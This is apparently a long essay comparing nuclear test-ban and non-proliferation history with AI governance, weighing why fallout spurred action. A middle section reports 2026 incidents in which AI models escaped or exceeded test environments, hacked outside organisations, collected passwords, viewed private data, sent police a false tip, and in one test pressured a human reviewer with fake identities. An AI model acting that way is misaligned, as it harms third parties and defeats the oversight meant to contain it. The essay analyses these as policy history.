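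Both sides had concerns besides detection. Eisenhower had wanted inspections partly to get "qualified observers" into a closed country, so Khrushchev's complaints about spying had some basis. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he also opposed inspections because they would have revealed how weak the Soviet Union was. Kennedy faced opposition at home. In May 1963 the staff of Senator Joseph Clark counted at most 57 votes for the American proposal, ten short of the two-thirds majority a treaty needs, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, considered seven inspections too few. A treaty with five inspections would probably have failed in the Senate, so a full ban was further away than the gap between three and five makes it look.

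### Why the treaty left out underground tests

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy called for better relations with the Soviet Union and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he said he would accept a ban that excluded underground tests. When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, according to a cable from the American envoy quoted in the U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. The envoys wanted to discuss a full ban, but found that every Soviet seismologist was out of town or busy. They finished the partial treaty in ten days.

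An explosion in the air produces a flash, a pressure wave and radioactive particles that aircraft can collect outside the testing country's borders. An underground explosion may be detectable from abroad only as a tremor. The negotiators avoided the dispute over inspection by excluding underground tests from the ban. Each country could check on the others with its own instruments, and the treaty created no agency or inspectors.

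The exclusion also suited the weapons laboratories. The Joint Chiefs dropped their opposition after Kennedy promised them a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. American and Soviet testing then continued for almost three decades:

| | Tests to the end of 1962 | Tests from 1963 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 300 | About 730 |
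| Soviet Union | About 220 | About 490 |

Almost all later tests were underground. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains that the treaty also forbids underground explosions whose debris crosses a border. But documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that both superpowers' tests sometimes sent debris across borders. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Fallout still dropped sharply. Strontium-90 in St Louis milk fell from about 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in early 1964 to about 9 by 1967.

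The treaty therefore worked as a health measure but did very little to limit the arms race. Kimball and Boese argue that it even made further limits harder to reach, because it removed the most visible and objectionable part of the race and public pressure faded. Governments did not complete a comprehensive test ban until 1996, and it has still not taken effect.

### Why Khrushchev changed his mind

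In April 1959, September 1961 and August 1962, the West offered to ban atmospheric tests and leave underground tests for later. Khrushchev refused each time, then accepted in July 1963. Any account of the treaty has to explain why he reversed his position as well as why the West made the offers.

The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives most of the credit to public protest. American records support part of this claim. Dulles, the Secretary of State, asked in 1958 whether better bombs were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". In April 1962 Kennedy wanted to move a Nevada test to the end of its series, apparently because he worried about photographs of the mushroom cloud. Protest also helps to explain why the West kept offering to ban the tests that caused fallout. But it did not prevent the record year of testing in 1962, and Khrushchev faced no voters.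 He did care about opinion abroad, especially in newly independent countries, and thought a partial ban would satisfy it, but this was just as true in 1961, when he refused one.

Emanuel Adler, a political scientist, argued in 1992 that a community of American scientists and strategists had developed the idea of arms control, carried it into government and passed it on to Soviet colleagues. His main case was the 1972 limits on missile defences, and his argument fits the start of the test ban talks better than their end. Eisenhower's science advisers told him that a ban could be policed and would preserve an American lead, and the Geneva experts' report led him to stop testing. In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which Soviet diplomats soon took up. All this work was about verifying a full ban,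 which was never agreed, and the 1963 treaty hardly needed it.

Fear of nuclear war after Cuba fits the timing better, since the crisis came after Khrushchev had refused a partial ban and before he accepted one. Burr and Montford judge that the crisis increased interest in a treaty on both sides. But Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial ban for about seven more months, and a ban on atmospheric tests would not have made the crisis any less dangerous. Cuba probably made both leaders want some kind of agreement, without determining what it would be.

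Both sides also hoped a ban would make it harder for other countries to get nuclear weapons. Kennedy worried most about China, and the Soviet Union about West Germany, which it feared might get access to them through a proposed NATO fleet. This motive would explain the timing of the change in the Soviet position, since relations between Moscow and Beijing broke down during the same weeks. The Soviet party published its grievances against the Chinese the day before the test ban talks opened. The outspoken wife of Andrei Gromyko, by then foreign minister, told the American ambassador that the treaty would let Moscow "call [Beijing] to account" when China tested. But Khrushchev brushed aside American hints about joint action against the Chinese programme, and American analysts doubted that a ban would stop any country from getting the bomb. China tested its first in October 1964. Most of the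 evidence on Soviet motives comes from American files, so it is a more reliable guide to what American officials believed than to what Khrushchev thought.

These explanations are compatible, but they probably would not have produced a ban if it had required either superpower to give up much. Both had just completed large series of tests, and both could continue underground. McNamara had advised Kennedy in 1962 that an atmospheric ban would let the United States go on testing without having to worry about Soviet cheating. Most likely, anger over fallout put atmospheric tests on the agenda and kept them there, while Cuba and the quarrel with China gave Khrushchev reasons to settle in 1963. Without that anger, there would have been little reason to choose a ban on atmospheric tests in particular.

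### Four features of fallout

Fallout had four features that made it an unusually easy danger to act on. The first was that it could be measured. A laboratory could measure the strontium-90 in a litre of milk, track its rise after a series of weapons tests, and have another laboratory repeat the work. The Atomic Energy Commission could dispute what a given dose would do to a child, but it could not dispute that the child had received that dose.

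Fallout also had identifiable victims. Newspapers could print the names and photographs of the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew, which made the danger real to people who would never read measurements of fallout in milk. The Marshall Islanders were just as identifiable but had less influence, because they lived under American administration and had no government of their own to demand an answer. Identifiable victims mattered when other people noticed them and a state was willing to defend them.

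The source of the fallout was known, because strontium-90 is almost entirely man-made and only three governments were exploding bombs in the 1950s. The physicist Joseph Rotblat even used Japanese chemists' analysis of the Bravo ash to work out that much of the bomb's energy came from splitting ordinary uranium, which the United States had not disclosed. Campaigners therefore knew which governments to petition and what to ask them to stop.

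Finally, fallout reached everyone, though in varying amounts. Californian children had about half as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children in St Louis, while German children born in the early 1950s had about the same as those in St Louis. Switzerland never had a bomb, but *Plutonium from Above-Ground Nuclear Tests in Milk Teeth* describes Swiss measurements of strontium-90 in the teeth of children born since 1950. American and Soviet tests contaminated milk in both countries, including the milk their leaders' grandchildren drank, so each government had something to gain from the other's restraint.

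Nuclear war was a far greater danger, but it lacked most of these features. Nobody could measure its probability, and there had been no victims since 1945. The treaty did little to reduce this danger. Governments moved nuclear tests underground because people knew that fallout was contaminating their children's milk.

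## How visible AI's dangers have become

AI's dangers have become easier to see since 2023. When leading researchers warned the public about AI that year, the catastrophes they feared had almost none of the four features that had made fallout easy to act on. In 2026, AI models broke into outside computer systems, and the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown. The harm from these break-ins has so far been small.

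### From a one-sentence warning to real incidents

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement gave no evidence, so the public had to rely on the signatories' judgment. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argued that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack was misleadingly simple and could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that had made the arms race so dangerous.

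On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bryant's *The Perfect Apocalypse* (2026) puts the number of AI agents involved at about 1,200. Anthropic then searched its own test records and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

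The two disclosures sounded alike but had different causes. OpenAI's models had escaped. Anthropic's models had internet access all along because of a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Their testing environment was therefore not properly sealed, although Daalder wrote in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that they had "broken out of a sealed testing environment".

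In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model tried eight times to leave an exercise that had become impossible, then attacked an outside organisation's machine. The model collected passwords, changed settings and viewed one person's private information. In its recorded reasoning, it almost always treated the machine as part of the exercise.

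The incidents Anthropic reported in October were milder. On 18 July a Claude model working through practice tasks sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The department's system flagged it as spam. Anthropic did not notice the tip until 28 September, and the police called the delay unacceptable, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Claude agents also sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which officials considered. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone.

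In September, between the July and October disclosures, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because a more capable system that behaved as OpenAI's agents had could do far more damage. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought that within six to twelve months such agents might set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

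The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but the US and Chinese governments, the two that mattered most, did not. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

*Kdo přežije ve věku AI* (2026), an article in the Czech news magazine Respekt, reports that people in the field had issued similar warnings for years, but that the wider public paid unprecedented attention only in September. The hacking had been public since July. In September, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the risk of human extinction, a senior colleague backed the warning, and the company's chief executive asked for a slowdown. The public seems to have reacted to frightened insiders at least as much as to the incidents themselves.

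### How AI compares with fallout

Independent laboratories could measure fallout, but the comparable facts about AI are in company records. Anthropic found its four cases by scanning 481 million transcripts, which are logs of what its models did, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Outsiders cannot repeat that search, though Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the four incidents. The company has also built a program that blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a human, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. That should produce faster and better counts, though they will still come from the company.

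Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are much less reliable than counts of incidents. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying 50 percent, but only because he hasn't "got a clue how to estimate the real number". The link between a child's radiation dose from nuclear fallout and cancer was also disputed, but scientists could say that twice as much fallout meant roughly twice the dose. Nobody has a comparable rule for using incidents such as the hacking of a company to estimate the risk that civilisation ends.

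AI incidents also have few publicly recognisable victims. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police are publicly known, but Anthropic is keeping most of the organisations in its October report confidential at their request. The person whose information a model viewed in January has not been publicly identified, unlike Aikichi Kuboyama of the *Lucky Dragon*. Other AI harms do have known victims. Several American families have sued chatbot companies after teenagers' suicides, and in 2025 California passed a law requiring companion chatbots to have precautions against self-harm. As with fallout, publicly known victims led to a rule on the specific thing that had hurt them.

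Some harm from AI is easier to trace to its source than other harm. Anthropic could match each action to a particular model because it kept logs, but the Philadelphia police did not know that an AI had written to them until the company told them. The Insider also describes a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website, which the research laboratory Transluce detected but could only presume came from agents connected to OpenAI. Harm from misuse is even harder to trace. Gibbons points out that a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, whereas much of the harm from AI will come later, when someone uses a released model maliciously. A criminal who runs a published model on a private computer leaves no logs with the developer, and people could reasonably blame the criminal, the developer or both.

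Fallout reached almost everyone, whereas the AI incidents have directly affected a few organisations. An AI takeover would affect everyone, but nobody has experienced one. People do encounter AI's effects on jobs, electricity bills and their neighbourhoods. In October, 84 percent of American voters saw AI as a threat to workers, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Reuters that Americans were more concerned about threats to jobs, health and safety than about falling behind China.

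People also benefit from AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57 percent of Americans called AI bad for society, but only 49 percent called it bad for them personally. Nobody benefited personally from strontium-90, so parents lost nothing by asking governments to keep it out of milk.

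### What the polls show

Reuters/Ipsos finished its September poll on the 20th, about a week after Amodei's essay appeared. It questioned 1,277 American adults online, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* gives these results:

| What the poll asked about | Answers |
|---|---|
| Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |
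| Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Whether AI's impact on society is positive or negative | 11% positive, 39% negative |
| Whether safe, responsible development matters more for the US than staying ahead | 73% safe development, 23% staying ahead |

The share who thought AI's impact negative had been 36 percent in August, so the increase is small enough to be chance. CNA reports that in early October 62 percent of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025. In May 2023, 61 percent of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The wording and samples vary, but about three in five Americans seem to have thought catastrophe possible long before the hacking became public,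 and the incidents have barely changed that figure.

The incidents may have changed how strongly people feel, which a question about what "could" happen does not measure. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". In an October AP-NORC poll, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast".

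People outside the United States also worried about AI. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in Britain in April, three months before the first disclosures, and 41 percent agreed that they were afraid of AI. In Australia, the share of respondents who thought AI's potential risks outweighed its potential benefits to society rose from 52 percent in 2024 to 64 percent in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026).

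Answers about extinction depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the October ABC poll asked whether various dangers posed a "high risk", only 33 percent said human extinction did, about half the share who tell Reuters that AI could get out of control. But 73 percent, including majorities in both parties, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the danger that AI models had actually demonstrated. This fits the idea that visible dangers unite people more than predicted ones, although without an earlier figure it is impossible to tell how much of the agreement came from the 2026 incidents.

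Support for a slowdown also depends on who else would slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September in which most wanted AI development to slow but not stop. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. A slowdown that bound both countries would satisfy both wishes, but a purely American one might lose support once opponents said it helped China. The Nation's editors noticed in 1945 that people feared a possible enemy more than atomic destruction, and the magazine sees the same pattern in today's AI race. None of these polls covers China. Its government would have to join any effective agreement and, like Khrushchev's, does not face voters.

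### Dread and measured harm

Research by the psychologist Paul Slovic suggests that it is normal for Americans' alarm about AI to look out of proportion to the harm these incidents have caused. His 1987 article in *Science*, "Perception of Risk", described studies in which groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both put nuclear power first. Experts put it twentieth, below swimming and bicycles, and put motor vehicles first. Only the experts' rankings closely followed estimates of each hazard's annual deaths.

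Slovic found that the public's judgments of a hazard depended on two factors, which he called dread and unknown risk. Dread is high when people feel they have no control over a hazard, when it could kill many people at once, and when those who bear the risk are not those who benefit. Unknown risk is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

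AI would probably score high on both factors too. That would explain why so many people feared it and wanted it regulated before any model had broken into a company. It also means a government can win public support for limits before anyone has died. Slovic's best example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time but brought much stricter regulation and enormous costs to the nuclear industry. Slovic thought people took it as a signal that the experts understood the technology less well than they had claimed. The Hugging Face attack could be a similar signal, because neither company initially knew about it, which matters more than the damage.

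Experts on nuclear power were calmer than the public, whereas some of the people who know AI best are, as Daalder observes, the most frightened. That makes it harder to dismiss public fear of AI as ignorance, but it does not make the fear accurate. Dread has led people to oppose nuclear power stations while tolerating coal, which has killed far more people per unit of electricity. Dread of AI could similarly produce strict rules for whichever danger is easiest to imagine, whether or not it is the worst.

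Dread also does not reliably lead to agreements between governments. People dreaded the atomic bomb in 1946, but the talks on controlling it failed. Fallout was both dreaded and measured, which gave campaigners an anxious public and a specific thing to ask governments to stop.

### Waiting for an AI Hiroshima

A September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article argues that nuclear arms control is a poor template for governing AI. Minval carries the article in Russian, and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarises it in Romanian. The article argues that public support is a particular problem for AI because the scale of the threat remains abstract. It says that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had got out of their test environments and alarmed Washington, but that the incidents were remote from most people's lives and had caused no large-scale damage. It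 therefore expresses doubt that they could create enough lasting pressure to build and maintain a system of oversight. It adds that AI had not yet had a moment like the use of atomic bombs in 1945, when fear turned into political action, and insists that the world cannot wait for one.

The stable poll figures support the argument about public pressure, but the account of 1945 is too simple, since the fear after Hiroshima did not produce a treaty. Even a catastrophe might not bring governments to agree, which is another reason not to wait for one.

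The British historian Timothy Garton Ash puts the chance of some AI disaster above 90 percent but doubts that a single one would be enough to bring governments together. His *Guardian* column of 22 August replied to a Chatham House paper which had argued that only a major crisis would make them cooperate on AI, a view he finds too optimistic. He argues that companies are competing for profit and the United States and China for power, as if ten rival corporations were each running a Manhattan Project. AI also has no obvious equivalent to the fear of mutual destruction that restrained the nuclear powers. And the first disaster would hurt some countries and companies much more than others, so the rest might carry on.

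The point about unequal harm seems the strongest. Fallout reached both superpowers, but the Chinese government might see an AI attack that crippled American hospitals as an American mistake. A disaster could even speed up the AI race. After Hiroshima, Stalin concluded that he needed a bomb, and governments might react to a spectacular AI cyberattack by seeking the AI that carried it out. The fallout case suggests that Garton Ash is also right to doubt the effect of a single shock. Castle Bravo started the protests, but public concern lasted because years of further tests kept adding strontium-90 to milk.

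*The Real Hiroshima Risk*, a hostile reply by the a.i.commons, reports that Yvette Cooper, the British foreign secretary, has also urged governments to act before an "AI equivalent" of Hiroshima. The reply argues that this distracts from the greater danger of a few corporations gaining control over how people think and get information. Opponents of nuclear testing had no such disagreement about what they feared.

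### Seeing the danger before the disaster

Tests can show what a model could do before it does serious harm. Garton Ash describes one in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Mythos model online. The model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the human reviewer into approving it. Because an organisation outside the company ran the test, the public did not have to rely on Anthropic's own records.

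Tests also have limits as a warning. They show what a model does in conditions the testers chose, and it may behave differently in ordinary use. A test that reveals hacking ability also shows military planners how useful the model would be. And because a well-run test harms no one, its result is unlikely to alarm people who do not already follow the subject.

People took at least one nuclear danger seriously on the strength of calculations alone. In 1983 American scientists published models in which smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight and caused a "nuclear winter", which nobody had ever observed. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that American and Soviet research on it had been a great stimulus to act. This is weak evidence that the research influenced him, because he was speaking years afterwards and had several other reasons to want arms cuts. But it suggests that the leader of a superpower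 can take a model's prediction seriously without a disaster. Persuading a few leaders may be easier than alarming the public.

Small incidents might add up to the same effect, or people might get used to them. Fallout accumulated physically, so each new series of tests raised the levels that newspapers were already reporting. AI incidents have no comparable running total. A company finds one, informs the victim, changes a setting and closes the case. Data breaches became routine news in this way. After the October incidents, however, the Trump administration told AI companies to notify victims and deal with any incidents their models had caused, according to The Insider. That goes further than the previous month's voluntary accord, but it concerns cleaning up afterwards and would not slow the companies down. More incidents may well lead to more small domestic rules like this one without ever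 leading to a treaty.

Many people still reject the extinction warnings. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Ferguson (2026) is suspicious of how suddenly everyone agreed on a slowdown, although he expects AI to cause other disasters, including a financial crisis and a pandemic. Others suspect the warnings are marketing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The incidents cannot settle the argument, because believers see them as early versions of a takeover and sceptics see them as badly configured tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that disaster has a fixed probability, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. That is reasonable, but it makes the warnings even harder to test, since the absence of a disaster could mean either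 that precautions worked or that they were never needed.

The most serious objection to relying on visible danger is that some AI disasters might leave no time to respond. Suppose that survivable disasters happen at an average rate of $w$ a year and unrecoverable ones at a rate of $c$, independently of each other. The chance that at least $n$ survivable disasters come first is

$$\left(\frac{w}{w+c}\right)^n.$$

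If survivable disasters are nine times as frequent as unsurvivable ones, the chance of getting at least one warning before it is too late is 90 percent. If Garton Ash is right that one will not be enough, and governments need three, the chance falls to 73 percent. If they need ten, it is 35 percent. The real rates are unknown and would not stay constant. Each warning might lead to precautions that lower $c$, while more capable models might raise it.

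A warning also has to come early enough for governments to act on it. Nine years passed between Castle Bravo and the test ban, and fallout remained much the same kind of danger throughout. Amodei worried about what AI agents might be able to do within a year.

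## Why most states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty

On 1 July 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 59 other countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The 59 promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, while the other three kept theirs. The treaty now has 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The NPT did not result from a public outcry comparable to the one over fallout. Most countries signed because they were better off without the bomb as long as their neighbours also went without, and because two rival superpowers were willing to deal with the exceptions. A similar treaty for AI would need both conditions.

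### The treaty's main articles

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office, divides its members into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, though France and China did not join until 1992. Article I forbids them to give anyone nuclear weapons or help other states make them. Under Article II, every other member promises not to make or accept them. Because the date is fixed, no other country can become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and any amendment needs the approval of all five.

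Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, including inspections, on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Previously the agency had inspected only particular projects. The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept any inspection. West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would burden their industries and learn their trade secrets while American competitors were exempt, so President Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American civilian plants to inspection too. Article III also bars members from selling nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards.

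In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of technology. It sets no limit on enrichment, so a member can enrich uranium almost to bomb grade without breaking the treaty, as long as the purpose is peaceful and inspectors can account for the uranium.

Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and an early end to the arms race. Non-aligned countries had wanted specific steps, such as a full test ban, but the superpowers agreed only to negotiate, with no deadline. The world's stockpile grew from about 40,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986. It had fallen to 12,241 by January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

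The treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members made it permanent, and the states without bombs lost their best means of pressing those with them to disarm. Any member can still leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

### Why states without bombs signed

Many signatories gave up very little. Countries such as Nepal had no prospect of building a bomb, and the treaty made it less likely that anyone near them would. For a country that could build one, the choice depended on its neighbours. Suppose a country loses $c$ by building a bomb, counting both money and foreign hostility. Between two neighbours, a country gains $v$ from being the only one with a bomb and loses $d$ if only the other has one. If both build, the weapons cancel out and each country loses $c$.

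| | Neighbour abstains | Neighbour builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Country abstains** | $0$ | $-d$ |
| **Country builds** | $v-c$ | $-c$ |

When $v < c < d$, neither country wants to build the bomb first, but each would build it if the other did. Mutual suspicion alone can leave both with expensive arsenals. A treaty with inspectors solves this without punishing anybody, because each side only needs assurance that the other isn't building a bomb. When $v > c$, a country wants the bomb even if its neighbour abstains, and only an outside penalty or reward worth more than $v-c$ will stop it.

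Sweden is a plausible example of a country that needed only assurance. It had spent two decades studying how to build a bomb before it signed in August 1968. Latin American governments had agreed in 1967 to keep their region free of nuclear weapons. *Into the bargain*, Jonathan Hunt's dissertation on the history of the NPT, argues that the talks behind that agreement helped states without bombs write their preferences into the NPT.

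Alliances made it less dangerous to face a nuclear-armed neighbour. The United States had promised to protect West Germany and Japan, but both were still cautious and did not ratify the treaty until 1975 and 1976 respectively. Countries without a nuclear ally got much weaker assurances. In June 1968 the UN Security Council welcomed promises by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to seek immediate Council action if anyone used nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear member of the treaty, but any permanent member could veto that action. India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962 and seen China test a nuclear bomb in 1964, did not sign.

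The superpowers also pressured reluctant states to join. South Korea signed in 1968 but started a secret weapons programme a few years later, when American troops began to leave. The United States threatened to reconsider its whole relationship with the country. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and soon gave up plans to buy a French plant for separating plutonium.

Civil benefits were probably the weakest of these motives. Article IV made the treaty easier to defend at home, but for many years countries could buy reactors without signing. India, for example, had American and Canadian reactors but did not intend to join.

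### Why rival superpowers worked together

"Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime" (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that the NPT needed both coercion by the superpowers and willing compliance by most other countries. Forcing every capable country to forgo the bomb would have been too great a burden. But if most complied willingly, the superpowers could coerce the few that would not, and their readiness to do so reassured the rest. Scholars used to explain the treaty either as a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed unequal rules on everyone else, or as a grand bargain, in which countries freely gave up the bomb in exchange for technology and a promise of disarmament.

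Each superpower also needed the other's help to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. If the United States had punished its allies for seeking them while the Soviet Union armed its own, the United States would have borne the burden of the policy and ended up weaker. Coe and Vaynman call the superpowers' arrangement collusion because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and put much of the burden on other states.

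The two governments could have done this in the 1950s, but each then saw advantages in letting selected allies have the bomb. The Soviet Union helped China's programme until 1959, and the United States considered a nuclear fleet shared with its NATO allies. Then France and China got their own weapons and became much harder to manage. Coe and Vaynman argue that this persuaded both superpowers that nuclear-armed allies were a bad idea.

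The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated well beyond what the treaty's text required. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* describes them sharing secret intelligence, devising export rules and meeting regularly, until other countries complained of "superpower collusion". In August 1977, for example, Soviet officials told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. After American and European pressure, South Africa abandoned the test, although it later built six bombs.

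The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes Coe and Vaynman's account of the motives. In *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews edited by Thomas Maddux and Diane Labrosse, Nuti argues that the superpowers reached agreement because the Soviet Union was approaching rough equality in strategic strength, which made war in Europe too dangerous for both. The Soviet Union's main worry was West Germany. A Soviet diplomat said at the time that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, whereas a West German one could bring on a third world war. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet government did not criticise it. West Germany had signed the NPT by then, and a nuclear India could help balance China.

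Hunt gives the superpowers less credit, concluding that Soviet–American cooperation was necessary for the treaty but not sufficient. Hunt argues that the Cold War hindered the treaty more than it helped, and that better relations between Washington and Moscow resulted from nuclear diplomacy more than they caused it. Johnson gave up the NATO fleet to get a treaty, partly in the hope of quieting protest against the Vietnam War.

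The Soviet silence in 1974 is hard to reconcile with any theory that the superpowers opposed new bombs everywhere. They seem to have enforced the rule when it suited both of them and relaxed it for useful friendly countries. But in all three accounts, the treaty needed both superpowers, which were still adding to their own arsenals but had found a shared interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

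### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963, when four countries had tested a nuclear bomb, President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine: the five that the treaty recognises, three that never joined it (India, Pakistan and Israel), and North Korea. Israel had probably built its first weapons before the treaty opened for signature, so only three of the nine have become nuclear powers since. More than thirty countries have explored acquiring nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining the treaty in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil.

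But Kennedy's figure is a poor baseline. He was arguing for a test ban, so he had reason to cite an alarming number, and a country that can build a bomb may not want one.

North Korea is the treaty's clearest failure. It joined in 1985, apparently to get Soviet power reactors, and did not let inspectors in until 1992. They soon found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. The government announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it a day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that the withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that only one day of notice remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The other members have never agreed on whether it legally left, and nothing in the treaty required it to return what it had acquired as a member.

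The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 with no agreed document, the third failure in a row. Members last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The United States and Iran argued throughout the conference. The United States accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Iran accused the United States and Israel of illegally bombing its nuclear sites. Iran had not reopened those sites to inspectors. Geo News reports that the draft failed even after the chairman cut its criticism of Iran, its concern about North Korea's weapons and its call for new American–Russian limits.

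Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the conference's failure on a single regional dispute, as in 2015 and 2022, and thinks that these conferences should not focus on such disputes. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds wider disagreement over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The treaty remains in force whether or not its members can agree on a statement about it. The war with Iran may harm the treaty more than the failed conference. The United States and Israel bombed Iran, a member that had no bomb, while nobody has attacked North Korea since it left the treaty and built one. Other governments may conclude that they would be safer with nuclear weapons than in the treaty.

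### How much the treaty itself caused

Nearly all the countries in the treaty have no nuclear weapons, while India, Pakistan and Israel, which stayed out, all have them. Some of this difference would exist even if the treaty had no effect, because countries that did not want nuclear weapons had the least reason to stay out. Argentina and Brazil did not join until the 1990s but never built a bomb, and Iraq and Libya tried to build one while they were members.

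In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this statistically and still found that treaty members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. But they define the regime as both the treaty and the superpowers' enforcement of it, so their result does not show what the treaty would have achieved alone.

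Other scholars emphasise outside pressure. Bell and colleagues (2023) credit American policy with much of the historical success of non-proliferation, but warn that its foundations are weakening, so the United States will have to "pay more" for each new promise of restraint. Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) explains the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by the behaviour of suppliers, buyers and the great powers that block sales. Buyers can play suppliers off against one another when suppliers compete, but not when they act as a cartel.

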